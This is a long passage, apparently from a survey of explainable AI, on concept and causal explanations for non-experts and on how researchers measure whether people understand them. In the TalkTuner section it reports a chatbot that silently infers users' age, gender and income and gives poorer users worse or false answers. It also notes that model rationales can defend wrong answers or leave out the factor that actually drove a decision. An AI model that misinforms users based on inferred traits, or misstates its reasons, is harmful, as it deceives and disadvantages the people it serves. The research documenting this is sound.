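People made 12.74 changes on average with SHAP and 10.21 with the diagram, a difference that was not statistically significant. Hoque and Mueller's explanation is that people who had the diagram spent more effort on the variables that did matter, but their averages hardly support this. Subtracting the useless changes leaves 7.06 useful ones with SHAP and 7.21 with the diagram, so nearly all of the reduction in useless changes carried over to the total. Eighteen people may have been too few to confirm the difference in total changes.

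Participants rated their understanding at 6.11 out of 7 with the diagram and 4.34 with SHAP, but trusted both about equally. The diagrams had at most about nine variables, far fewer than the 37 concepts in Ramaswamy and colleagues' bedroom explanation. Three machine-learning researchers who tried the full system asked for disclaimers, because an arrow that is correct for one task or domain may not be correct in general.

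### Loan officers looking for unfairness

Indirect paths matter most when someone suspects discrimination. For *Towards Responsible AI*, Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues (2022) held workshops with six loan officers and six data scientists at a bank in Italy, using 1,000 real loan applications. They also showed participants a simple causal diagram. One data scientist followed the path from gender through the credit risk level to the loan decision, and said the bank would have to ask whether it accepted that influence and how it calculated credit risk. A chart of direct effects could have shown zero for gender, so the question might not have come up.

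A loan officer asked whether they could remove gender from the diagram. That would hide the path without changing any loan decision. To remove gender's influence, the bank would have to change how it calculates credit risk or how much the decision depends on that risk.

The researchers then built a prototype called FairHIL, whose causal diagram uses thicker arrows for stronger relationships and gold for features the user considers sensitive. Eight loan officers and nine data scientists tried it in one-hour sessions. According to Nakao and colleagues, all of them found the diagram very intuitive. One participant noticed "indirect ways that age can affect the result". A loan officer said the diagram confirmed what experience had suggested, that age matters more than gender or citizenship.

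It is hard to tell from Nakao and colleagues' study whether people read the diagram correctly. The researchers did not measure task success because they considered fairness too subjective. But they could have asked questions with right answers, such as having participants trace a path or predict what would happen if a feature changed. Four of the eight loan officers had trouble with "sensitive feature", and five had trouble with "target", the outcome that a model predicts. They often thought that both terms meant any feature that mattered to the decision.

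Even a data scientist in the workshops was unsure whether the numbers of accepted and rejected loans came from the model or from the original data. FairHIL has separate tabs for the model and the original data. If a diagram of past decisions shows an effect of age, the bank's staff may have treated older applicants differently, but a new model won't necessarily do the same.

### What people look up when the arrows are not enough

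Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied how people combine a diagram with written explanations. Their system, CoNS-Explorer, produces two texts from the same causal model: one that states the relationships and conditions directly, and a story that presents the same facts through a fictional character.

In one study, 24 people with little or no knowledge of causal inference worked on six problems about growing rice, tutoring and supply chains. They could change values in an interactive diagram and consult a direct text or a story at any time. All 24 used the diagram or its numbers and colours to orient themselves. Twenty used the direct text to check details, including one who could not tell whether an arrow stood for a positive or a negative effect. A plus or minus sign on the arrow would have shown this. Twenty-three used the story or saw some value in it, including one who learned from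 it why rice with a larger leaf area is more likely to fall over. But seven people found the characters and plot distracting.

Seventeen participants mentioned competing paths or similar difficulties. For instance, extra nitrogen can raise rice yield through one path and lower it through another, by making the plants fall over. One person wanted to know how changing one factor would affect another if everything else stayed the same. That would isolate a single path, but a farmer deciding how much nitrogen to use needs the combined effect of all the paths.

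In a separate experiment, 240 people saw the same diagrams with either the direct text or the story and answered six questions. They got 87.9% right with the direct text and 91.5% with the story. The main analysis did not show that the story helped overall, but a second analysis found a significant benefit. The gain was clearest for the two questions about total effects, at about 9 percentage points. These questions test whether people realise that holding a mediator fixed removes part of an effect. Deng and colleagues suggest that the sequence of events in a story helps people remember the chain from cause to effect.

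The questions were probably too easy to reveal much, since 76.7% of participants answered all six correctly. Only people who understood correlation and the basic idea of controlling for a variable could take part. Because everyone had the diagrams, the experiment can't show whether the diagrams helped.

### Arrows that stand for arguments

Some diagrams look causal but show the reasons a language model gives for its answer. *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turns these reasons, called a rationale, into a map whose arrows stand for support or objection. An arrow from "no long experience" to "do not invite" would mean only that the model gave Maria's lack of long experience as a reason. If gender affected the answer but the model never mentioned it, as in Matton and colleagues' nursing example, the map would have no node for gender.

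The maps in the experiment could not have shown what caused an answer, because the researchers chose the answers first and then had GPT-5.4 write rationales for them. The 204 participants each solved 15 puzzles, either verbal or visual, answering once on their own and again after seeing a rationale as a map or as text. Five of the 15 rationales defended a wrong answer.

For verbal puzzles, people who saw maps followed wrong rationales 14 percentage points less often than people who saw text, and reached the right answer despite a wrong rationale 13 points more often. The benefit came from the hard puzzles. For visual puzzles, maps made people 23 points less likely to overcome a wrong rationale. Yet people were less satisfied with maps than with text for the verbal puzzles and more satisfied with them for the visual ones, so a designer who followed users' preferences would have chosen the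 wrong format both times.

Wang and colleagues think that a map lets people check a verbal argument step by step, but that visual puzzles require them to check the picture, which the map replaces with abstract statements. Many participants asked for highlights on the picture itself. An explanation of an image classifier should probably also highlight the photo and keep each concept next to the part it refers to.

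### Changing a concept and watching the output

A what-if control lets users change a concept and see the recomputed output for themselves. When Hoque and Mueller interviewed ten people about services such as online credit card approval, eight described repeatedly changing their details to work out how the system decided. Eight also said they compared themselves with friends who had received different decisions. With a switch for each concept, Maria could enter her classmate's qualifications, then her brother's, and see the output for each.

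Controls can also help users find concepts whose effects depend on each other. If an employer invites applicants with either a degree or long experience, an applicant with both can discover that she loses the invitation only when she switches off both.

However, a control will usually give an answer even when the question makes no sense. If an applicant sets her age to 22 and her experience to twenty years, the software will still compute a score. It may be a wild guess, because the model has never seen such a person. Outcome-Explorer therefore has a "realism meter" that rates combinations from "rare" to "common". It sorts the real cases into groups and uses the probability that a new case belongs to a particular group:

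P(group | case) = P(group) × P(case | group) ÷ (the same product added up over all groups)

This formula assumes that the case belongs to one of the groups, so it can make an impossible case look common. Suppose two equally large groups of applicants have average ages of 25 and 50, with a standard deviation of 5 years in each. An applicant aged 120 fits neither group, but is so much closer to the older one that the formula gives almost exactly 1 for that group, which the meter would show as "common". Counting similar real applicants would be safer. The 18 participants in the experiment did not have the meter, so their results don't show whether it helps.

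Concepts that normally change together pose another difficulty. If the software holds long experience fixed when an applicant adds a degree, it shows only the degree's direct effect. If degrees lead to long experience and the software lets experience change too, it will show her an expected score of 0.70. Nobody actually scores 0.70, since four in five graduates score 0.8 and get invited, while the rest score 0.3 and don't. "An 80% chance of an invitation" would be a better display, because a score of 0.70 seems to guarantee one.

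Estimating a concept from its causes can also erase what is known about a person. In Outcome-Explorer, users can release a concept they have set, and the software then estimates it this way. Suppose Maria releases "long experience" in a similar tool. The software would replace the value for her two years of work with 0.8, the average for graduates, and her score would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 although nothing about her had changed. A counterfactual would keep whatever made her career short, just as Toker and colleagues keep the noise when they compute an altered nurse's career.

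A control may also edit a concept score without editing the input. Researchers have given people sliders for this in experiments on blackjack and dermatology, and sliders are easy to add to a concept bottleneck model. A slider shows how the last part of the model responds to its scores, but not how the whole model would respond to a different input. The model described earlier scores "degree" at 0.9 for graduates from a favoured postcode and 0.8 for other graduates. If a rejected graduate moves the slider from 0.8 to 0.9 and the decision changes, she could conclude that she needs a better degree, when she has only raised the score to the level the model gives graduates from the favoured postcode. To learn what a different CV would achieve, she would have to edit the CV and run the whole model.

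### Browsing concepts without changing them

Many interactive tools let people explore concepts but not change them. Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *ConceptExplainer*, built one for an image classifier called GoogleNet, using ACE to find concepts and TCAV to score them. It has views at three levels:

- For the whole model, a map groups similar concepts, such as stripes on zebras and on lionfish.
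- For a class, a list ranks its concepts by influence and links them to similar concepts in other classes.
- For a single photo, a chart shows how each concept influenced the prediction, with outlines that mark the concepts in the photo.

Moving between levels can explain an odd result. "Urban background" was influential for several kinds of vehicle but not for jeeps. The individual photos showed many of the jeeps in deserts or woods, which may be the reason.

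Ten people with no expertise in deep learning tested the tool, though nine of them were graduate students in computer science. Some discovered that photos of real tigers had the label "tiger cat". The tool could not answer some of the testers' questions, such as why photos with strong positive influences still got the wrong label, or why the letters of the word "police" lowered the score for "police van". Answering the first question requires comparing two classes, because a concept can raise the score for the right class but raise the score for a wrong class more.

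Huang and colleagues raise a further question about concepts in combination. "Snowy background" and "white fur" both make the label "white wolf" more likely, but do they have an extra effect together? The tool scores each concept separately, so it can't say. One could find out by editing a photo into four versions. Suppose the probability of "white wolf" is 0.05 with neither concept, 0.15 with snow alone, 0.30 with white fur alone and 0.90 with both. The extra effect is then

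0.90 − 0.15 − 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.50

Two switches beside the photo would let a user discover this without any arithmetic.

### Adjusting a chatbot's picture of its user

Chatbots can adapt their answers to a user's apparent age or income without mentioning it. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built TalkTuner to make this visible. They had language models write conversations with imaginary users, then trained linear probes to read the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of a Llama 2 chatbot. A dashboard beside the chat shows the current estimates. If the user pins one of them, say "male", the software changes the activations and the chatbot answers again:

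new activations = old activations + N × (direction for "male")

N sets the strength of the change. To test the controls, the researchers asked 30 questions per attribute under opposite settings, such as male and female. GPT-4 matched the answers to their settings correctly 93% to 100% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The controls clearly change the answers, but this test compares two artificial settings. When the researchers set socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot claimed there were no direct flights to Hawaii. This is reason to suspect that it misinforms poorer people, but the conversation had not changed. The altered activations may also be unlike any that a real conversation produces. Chen and colleagues also assume the chatbot represents the four attributes independently, although education and income are usually correlated. A direct test would be to write conversations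 that suggest a low income and see whether the chatbot gives the same false answer.

Nineteen people, most with science or technology backgrounds, used the dashboard to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns of conversation, its estimates of users' age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over whole conversations, the estimates were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Even when an estimate was wrong about the user, it could match the chatbot's answers. For example, one man kept getting suggestions for dresses while the dashboard showed him as female.

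Nearly half of the participants found biased answers by changing the settings. One user's ten-day trip to the Maldives shrank to eight days when they set socioeconomic status to low, and a woman got better answers after pinning her gender as male. These discoveries often reduced trust in the chatbot, which is sensible if the bias is real and not just variation between runs. Five participants found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's estimates of them, and one said it might be unpleasant for a poor person to have to mark themselves as poor. Another said that if the chatbot was going to make these estimates anyway, they would rather be able to see and adjust them.

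A more recent system, *DimSteer* (2026), uses similar controls for writing. It looks for the main ways a model's activations vary for a given prompt, labels them and turns them into sliders for style. In its user study, 16 people revised drafts with these sliders and with ordinary written instructions, using the same language model for both. A mislabelled slider does less harm here than in a hiring tool that shows applicants only a new score, because writers can read the new draft and see what has changed.

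## How a non-expert's understanding is measured

After an applicant reads an explanation or tries out a slider, a researcher can ask whether she understands the hiring software, or test her with questions she will get wrong if she doesn't. The two methods often give different results. The test questions also have to cover what she needs to know, because people can predict most of a model's decisions without knowing what causes them.

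### The model, its errors and the task

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, went through 32 studies that tested explanations on people. They found that every measure of performance concerned one of three things:

- how the model decides, such as whether the software will invite Maria
- when the model errs, such as whether it is wrong to reject her
- how the task itself works, such as whether she would do the job well

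People need different kinds of understanding. According to Chen and colleagues, a doctor or a loan officer mainly wants to get the task right. A rejected loan applicant may care more about how the model decides, especially its errors, because she may want to appeal.

An explanation computed from the model alone can teach people how the model decides. Chen and colleagues prove that, once people have seen the model's output, such an explanation can't help them spot errors or find the right answer unless they add knowledge of their own. The explanation is computed without the right answer, so it adds no information about that answer. Their example is an alien who knows no human language and sees the word "basketball" highlighted in an article. The alien can learn that the model links this string of letters to the category "sports", but not whether the link makes sense. Similarly, an applicant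 told that the software relied on her postcode can object only because she already believes that postcodes shouldn't matter.

That knowledge can also mislead. Chen and colleagues describe a model that detects fake hotel reviews partly by the word "Chicago". Most people would think the word is irrelevant, but the fake reviews were about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to name the city instead of a particular street. Patients and doctors bring different knowledge to an explanation, so a study with doctors can't show whether patients would catch the same errors.

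### Matching the test to the kind of understanding

| Test | Example for the hiring software | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output for a new input | Will the software invite this applicant? | How the model decides |
| Predict the response to a changed concept | Would it still invite her without her degree? | What causes the model's decisions |
| Correct a false belief about the system | Does a degree ever change who gets invited? | Depends on the belief |
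| Decide with the model's help | Would this applicant do the job well? | The task and the model's errors |

A non-expert may have false beliefs about what a system can do, as well as about how it decides. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), for example, examines whether explanations let people identify the limitations of a system that answers questions about pictures.

The hiring rule shows why predicting outputs is a weak test of causal understanding. Suppose someone believes that the software invites everyone with a degree and nobody else. Among applicants with a degree, 80% get an invitation, and among the rest, 70% don't. If the test has equal numbers of applicants with and without a degree, this person will predict 75% of the decisions correctly.

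Now the researcher adds a degree to each CV that lacks one, removes it from each CV that has one, and asks the person for new predictions. The software's decisions stay the same because they depend only on experience. The person's predictions all flip, so their accuracy drops from 75% to 25%.

A person can predict a model's output for a new input from observation alone, but predicting how the model would respond to a changed concept requires knowing the effect of an intervention. *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* illustrates the difference with two medical questions. Asking what a feature on a tissue slide indicates about a disease is a question about observation, while asking whether a treatment would cure the patient is about intervention.

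Chen and colleagues describe two other tests of understanding. Lucic and colleagues had people alter an input to change the model's output, and Wang and Yin asked people which feature influenced the model most. Altering the input is harder. Maria could name the most influential feature by finding the longest bar in a chart, but to change the output she would also have to know that two more years of work won't be enough.

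Good decisions made with a model's help are even weaker evidence that a person understands what causes its predictions. A recruiter may decide well by following an accurate model blindly, or by ignoring it and relying on long experience of hiring.

### How a simulatability test works

A simulatability test measures how well people can predict a model's outputs after seeing explanations. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran such tests with 1,150 people recruited online, using heatmaps that highlight the parts of a photo that mattered to an image classifier. The same procedure works for concept explanations:

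1. Put each person in one group only. One group sees explanations and another does not.
2. Show everyone five photos with the classifier's outputs, adding the explanations for the first group.
3. Show seven new photos without outputs or explanations, and ask what the classifier will answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 twice with new photos.
5. Compare the groups' accuracy.

A prediction is correct if it matches the classifier's output, even if that output is wrong. The score is

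utility = (accuracy of people who saw explanations) ÷ (accuracy of people who did not)

A utility score of 1 means the explanations made no difference. In one test, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background of the photo. People without explanations correctly predicted 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% of its outputs in the three rounds. People who saw the most useful kind of heatmap correctly predicted 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1%. Dividing the second set of percentages by the first gives ratios of 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, for an overall utility of 1.34.

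Ratios from different tasks are hard to compare. If explanations raise accuracy from 50% to 75%, the utility is 1.5, but if they raise it from 80% to 90%, the utility is 1.125. Both improvements eliminate half of the errors, so the normalised gain that Mayne and colleagues used for language models' explanations is 0.5 in each case. This makes it a better measure for comparing easy tasks with hard ones.

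Colin and colleagues hide the explanations during the test because an explanation can give away the answer. If the heatmap were red for every "wolf" and blue for every "husky", people could score 100% without learning anything about the classifier.

People can also predict a model's decisions correctly with a wrong idea of its rule. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would classify line graphs with highlighted sections. Because the researchers had invented the graphs and the rule, participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Some predicted the AI's decisions accurately but, when asked what pattern it used, described the wrong one. Studies can detect this by also asking people to state the rule.

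Even when the highlights were entirely correct, only some participants did well. An average score can hide this split. If 40% of people predict every output correctly and the other 60% guess between two options, the average accuracy is 70%, the same as if everyone had understood the model moderately well. Researchers should report how many people did well, especially if each applicant will get an explanation only once.

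Explanations need to be tested with people because, in two studies, more faithful explanations did not always lead to better understanding. Baer and colleagues varied how much of the highlighting was in the right place. Accuracy was lower at 70% than at 100%, but fell no further at 55%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Colin and colleagues found that a standard faithfulness score did not predict which heatmaps would be useful to people. Both studies used highlighting, so the relationship may differ for named concepts.

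### The System Causability Scale

Questionnaires are cheaper than tests. Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, introduced the System Causability Scale, on which users rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "Causability" is their word for how well an explanation gives a user causal understanding, in terms of effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. To illustrate the scale, a doctor rated a well-known tool that estimates a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease:

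| Statement, in short | Doctor's rating |
|---|---|
| The data covered the relevant known causes in enough detail | 3 |
| I understood the explanations in the context of my work | 5 |
| I could change how much detail I saw | 5 |
| I understood the explanations without support | 5 |
| The explanations helped me understand causality | 5 |
| I could combine the explanations with what I know | 3 |
| I noticed no inconsistencies between explanations | 5 |
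| Most people would quickly learn to understand them | 3 |
| I needed no further references, such as medical guidelines | 4 |
| The explanations came promptly and efficiently | 5 |

The score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50, in this case 43 ÷ 50 = 0.86. The lowest possible score is 0.20, and someone who is neutral about everything scores 0.60, so the score can't be read as a percentage. Adding up the ratings assumes that the steps between them are equal, which Holzinger and colleagues acknowledge may not be true.

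All ten statements are worded so that agreeing favours the system, so a person who ticks "agree" throughout without reading gives it a score of 0.80. The older usability questionnaire that Holzinger and colleagues based their scale on mixes favourable and unfavourable statements, which makes such answers easier to detect.

The scale is useful for finding out whether an explanation arrived too late or had too little detail, but it doesn't test causal understanding. Only two of the statements mention causes, and both measure opinion. An applicant whose rejection email falsely gives her missing degree as the reason could strongly agree that the email helped her understand causality. *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*, a survey of the medical literature, also cautions that measuring how causal an explanation is may not help doctors detect how an intervention would change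 a model's output.

Several statements fit doctors better than applicants like Maria, who has no medical guidelines to consult and isn't reading the explanation as part of her work.

### When ratings and performance disagree

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports two online experiments that compared ratings with performance. Participants saw photos of meals and a simulated AI that judged, with 75% accuracy, whether the fat content was above a certain level. One kind of explanation showed four meals that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

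In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. They got 64% right with either kind of explanation, but trusted the AI more when it showed similar meals. In the second, other participants judged the fat content themselves with the AI's advice, and 65 of them saw both kinds of explanation. These 65 trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, and 63% preferred that version. But when the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer 63% of the time with similar meals and 48% of the time with ingredients.

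Ratings of understanding didn't show this difference either. Participants rated both kinds of explanation about the same on the statement "I understand how the AI made this recommendation." A designer who relied on preferences would have chosen the ingredient lists, even though they were worse at helping people catch mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

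The researchers suspect that the explanations worked differently because people paid attention to different things. Someone who has to predict the AI's answer must study the explanation, while someone judging a meal can simply accept the advice. Asking people to think aloud may also make them study the explanation. When 11 people judged the meals while describing their thoughts, eight preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as most people had in the prediction experiment. An applicant reading a rejection email at home has nobody prompting her to think it through, so she may learn less from it than people do in a laboratory.

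The timing of a rating also matters. In the loan experiment by Chromik and colleagues, people rated their understanding several times and gave high ratings until they saw their test results. The 40 people who had a moderator lowered their average rating from 4.60 to 3.95 out of 7 after writing down how the model worked. Among the 107 people online, who spent less time on the task, writing it down made little difference, and taking the test didn't lower their ratings either. A survey at the end of the study would therefore have missed the overconfidence if the researchers had not first shown people their results.

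On the rating scale, a 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the facts in a loan request, and a 7 meant also understanding how those facts interact. People evidently still overestimated what they knew, despite these clear definitions.

More recent evidence is slightly more favorable to ratings. Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings were related to how well those people predicted the AI's decisions, but only in the group that saw entirely correct explanations. This helps little in practice, because users usually can't tell whether an explanation is correct. Ratings are still worth collecting, since people may ignore an explanation they find unpleasant or tiring, but researchers should also test performance.

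### Agreement and justified trust

Some researchers measure trust by how often people accept a model's advice. Trust is justified only if people accept good advice and reject bad advice, and the overall rate of agreement can't show this. Suppose a model is right in 80 out of 100 yes-or-no cases:

| Person | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice rejected | Agreement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
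| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 80% |
| Catches some errors | 0 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| Doubts the wrong cases | 10 | 0 | 90% | 70% |

A person who always agrees with the model makes fewer correct decisions than one who catches its errors, and two people who agree with it equally often can differ by 20 percentage points in how many decisions they get right. A study should therefore report separately how often people accept correct and incorrect advice.

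Agreement also depends on what people already believe. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, people agreed with a model more often when its explanation matched their intuitions, and also when the researchers removed the information that let them use those intuitions.

### The controls a study needs

A *no-explanation group* shows how much people would have understood without explanations. In the meal experiment, people without the AI judged 46% of the meals correctly. Those given its advice but no explanations got 68% right, and those given both got 74%. Of the total improvement of 28 percentage points, 22 came with the advice alone. Without the no-explanation group, one might credit the explanations with all 28.

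A *placebo explanation* looks like an explanation but contains no information about the model. It shows whether people did better merely because they had something extra to look at. Colin and colleagues used heatmaps computed from the photo alone, which had utilities of 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94 in their three tests. These scores are so close to 1 that it is hard to tell whether a wrong explanation is worse than none, as the researchers conclude. For a concept explanation, a placebo could be a list of concepts chosen at random.

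Ratings of how helpful an explanation was can only be compared with ratings of a placebo, because people who got no explanation have nothing to rate. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compares placebo explanations with ones that people can act on, and its group that got no explanations skipped the helpfulness questions. If people rate placebos as highly as real explanations, the ratings don't measure what people learned.

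The test also needs cases where the model is wrong. Most people can recognise a wolf, so they can predict an accurate classifier's outputs by looking at the animal and ignoring the explanation. Colin and colleagues prevented this by using equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, so someone who always named the true animal would match the classifier only half the time. But this mix makes the model look much less accurate than it is, so people may trust it less than they would in normal use. Researchers who want to measure trust need a realistic share of errors and enough cases to include a fair number of them.

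### Language models as stand-ins for people

Comparing dozens of explanation methods would take thousands of participants. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, gave the test to language models instead. The language model reads a description of the task and the concepts that matter most to a text classifier, each shown as a short list of words. It then sees examples with the classifier's outputs, sometimes with a local explanation for each, and predicts the outputs for new texts. The researchers ran 24,560 versions of the experiment with GPT-4o-mini for about $7.

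The pattern-finding technique behind CRAFT ranked first overall, and two other techniques ranked below giving no explanation. Two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 produced similar rankings, but Poché and colleagues acknowledge there is no proof that people would produce the same ones.

Explanations made no clear difference when GPT-4o-mini was given the names of the classes. If the task is to predict whether a classifier will label a biography "surgeon" or "dentist", a language model can predict the label from the biography alone. The researchers therefore replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0" in some experiments, and the explanations clearly helped in those.

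In September 2026, a team with the same lead author published a critique, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026). They first confirmed the general ranking with different classifiers and a newer stand-in. They then gave stand-ins only the task description and the class names, without explanations or examples of the classifier's outputs. On several datasets, the stand-ins still predicted more than 70% of the outputs.

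The classifier had got half of the test texts wrong, so a stand-in that always gave the right answer would have matched it only 50% of the time. To reach 70%, a stand-in that matched all of the classifier's right answers would also have to match 40% of its errors, and more if it missed any of the right answers. The stand-ins must therefore have made many of the same mistakes as a classifier they had never seen, perhaps because some texts are misleading to any reader.

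A useless explanation can score well under these conditions. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method's main concept for "dentist" was a list including "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty", presented as evidence against that class. Another method's list included "Dentistry" and "teeth". The stand-in averaged 71.2% with each method.

Hiding the class names created a different problem, because an explanation could then score well just by revealing them. Poché and colleagues invented an explanation in which each concept was the name of a class, so that the reason for "Class_0" was "surgeon". This does not describe how the classifier recognises surgeons, but it lets the stand-in work out what "Class_0" means, and it scored higher than every real method. Some of the real methods may owe part of their scores to the same effect, since a list of concepts that includes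 "Dentistry" also gives away the class. A person using the classifier would already know the class names, so revealing them would not help.

The critique recommends including such an empty explanation as a control, using more of the classifier's errors, and choosing tasks that a language model can't easily solve by itself. In the experiments with visible class names, explanations helped most when the classes were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance. Explanations gave three of the four stand-in language models a small advantage, but Llama 3.1 8B did worse with them.

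All four stand-ins were fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and answered without writing out their reasoning first. A larger model might make better use of explanations, but it would also be better at classifying the texts without them. Even a stand-in that uses explanations well may not learn the same things from them as a person would, and the one Hong and Roth used often disagreed with people on the same questions. Stand-ins are therefore better suited to screening out poor explanations before a study than to replacing its participants.

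## What people learned from concept explanations in experiments

Researchers have tested concept explanations on people watching a computer game, blackjack players, people sorting emails and the driver of a real self-driving car. In some experiments, people who saw concepts did better than people who didn't, but in one they did worse than random guessing. Much of the disagreement between these results comes from differences in the tasks, which range from predicting a system's next move to spotting a fraudulent email.

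### Predicting what a game-playing agent will do

Miller argued in his survey that people want explanations to give causes. Madumal, Miller and colleagues tested whether causes also help people predict in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019). They trained an agent to play StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players construct buildings and try to destroy their opponent's. They drew a causal diagram of nine quantities in the game, such as the number of supply depots, and a program learned the equations for the arrows while the agent trained.

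The 120 participants watched five clips of the agent playing and could ask why it had or hadn't taken an action. Someone who asked why it hadn't built barracks, for example, learned that it preferred more supply depots because its goal was to destroy more units and buildings. Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. They got two points for a correct prediction and one for "I don't know".

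People who saw causal explanations averaged 10.90 points out of 16, compared with 8.53 for people who had only watched the clips. Hardly anyone answered "I don't know", so they made about 5.5 correct predictions out of 8 instead of 4.2. A third group, told only which quantity each action was likely to increase, averaged 8.97. That group also had a text and a diagram, so the benefit of the causal explanations didn't come just from having extra material to look at. A more detailed causal version, which split the actions into smaller steps, scored 10.20. This was not significantly better than no explanation, but with 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

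The groups did not differ significantly in how they rated their understanding, or in how much they trusted the agent.

The diagram describes how actions change the game, not how the agent chooses its next move. Even if the agent built depots without aiming to destroy the enemy, the explanation would still mention that goal. The learned equations predicted 94.7% of the agent's actions, so it at least behaved as if it had such goals. But someone had to draw the diagram by hand, which is much easier for a simplified game with four actions than for a hiring model that reads CVs.

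### Finding out what an image classifier relies on

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, tested whether users could tell which properties of a picture an image classifier relies on. The pictures showed two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. When the legs were ambiguous, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. The shape of the animals' blocks also correlated with leg position. The classifier relied mostly on the legs, but colour and block shape also influenced it.

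The researchers collected answers from 240 people with academic degrees and analysed those from 192. Everyone watched three tutorial videos, saw one kind of explanation and marked each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the classifier. One group saw 50 pictures sorted by how sure the classifier was of each animal. Another saw rows of altered copies of a picture, in which the animal gradually turned into the other kind. The third saw concepts that an algorithm had discovered, each shown as a row of pictures with highlighted regions and no name.

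| Attribute | Correct answer | Sorted pictures | Altered copies | Discovered concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | relevant | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour | relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Average | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

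Guessing would give 50%, so the concepts misled people. About four in five participants in that group thought the background mattered, and two in three thought colour didn't. One wrote that if the legs were relevant, the system should have highlighted only the legs and part of the spine, but it had highlighted at least the whole animal every time. Highlighting the whole animal also can't show whether its colour or its shape was important.

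These results are evidence against explanations that use unnamed patterns, but they are weaker evidence about named concepts. The discovered patterns correlated only weakly with the classifier's score (0.21 to 0.34), and participants had to work out what each one meant. An explanation that named a concept, such as "blue body", and gave its effect would have avoided both problems.

The altered copies were not significantly better overall than the sorted pictures. They were better for legs and colour but worse for the background, because the software had changed it slightly along with everything else. Twelve people noticed the change and concluded that the background mattered. An unintended edit can therefore mislead the reader as well as distort an estimated effect.

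Some people ruled out colour because they had seen both animals in both colours and expected a cause to work every time. "Blue makes the software more likely to answer Peeky" would be a better explanation for them than "colour matters".

The researchers determined the correct answers by changing one attribute at a time and rerunning the classifier. Changing the block shape altered 3.9% of the classifier's labels, and bending the animal altered 3.6%. Shape counts as relevant because changing it moved the score in a fairly consistent direction, while bending the animal moved it up or down at random. Someone who said bending mattered was wrong about the overall pattern but could have been right about a particular picture.

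### How many concepts people can use

Even when an explanation names its concepts, people still have to recognise them. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 people recruited online, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Participants saw a photo and a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and ticked the ones they could find. The software added up the weights of the ticked concepts to give a score for each of four kinds of scene, and participants chose the kind of scene they thought the classifier had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example photos for each kind of scene instead of concepts.

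| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the photo that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Median time per photo | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Correct predictions | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

In the last row, the three percentages for concept explanations are based on predictions that Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated, not ones people made themselves. Each prediction was the scene that scored highest given the concepts a person had ticked. Ramaswamy and colleagues had chosen photos for which correct ticks would always lead to the classifier's answer, so more than a third of the predictions were wrong because people missed concepts or saw ones that weren't there. The advantage over example photos is at most 4.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance because scores varied widely within each group.

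The experiment shows how well people can follow an explanation while looking at it, but not what they remember afterwards. Participants also had to recognise the concepts on their own, which a concept bottleneck model would do for them.

Participants then chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, after seeing how often each matched the classifier's answer. The most popular choice was 16 (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%), while only 6% chose 64. The researchers' recommended limit of 32 is high, since most people wanted fewer concepts and recognition had already dropped by more than ten points at 16.

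Longer lists of concepts can also add very little. *Clarity* (2026), which had people judge whether a model was right by looking only at its concepts, gives the example of a photo of chaparral, a kind of shrubland, with 13 labelled concepts. One model listed 20 concepts, 10 of them correct. Another listed 54, 11 of them correct, so a reader would have to go through 34 more concepts to get one more that was correct.

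### Wrong beliefs about a self-driving car

The driver of a self-driving car doesn't have time to read a list of 16 concepts before reacting. In an example from MIT News, a car inexplicably brakes and blocks an oncoming emergency vehicle. A driver who misunderstands why the car stops may not know when to take over.

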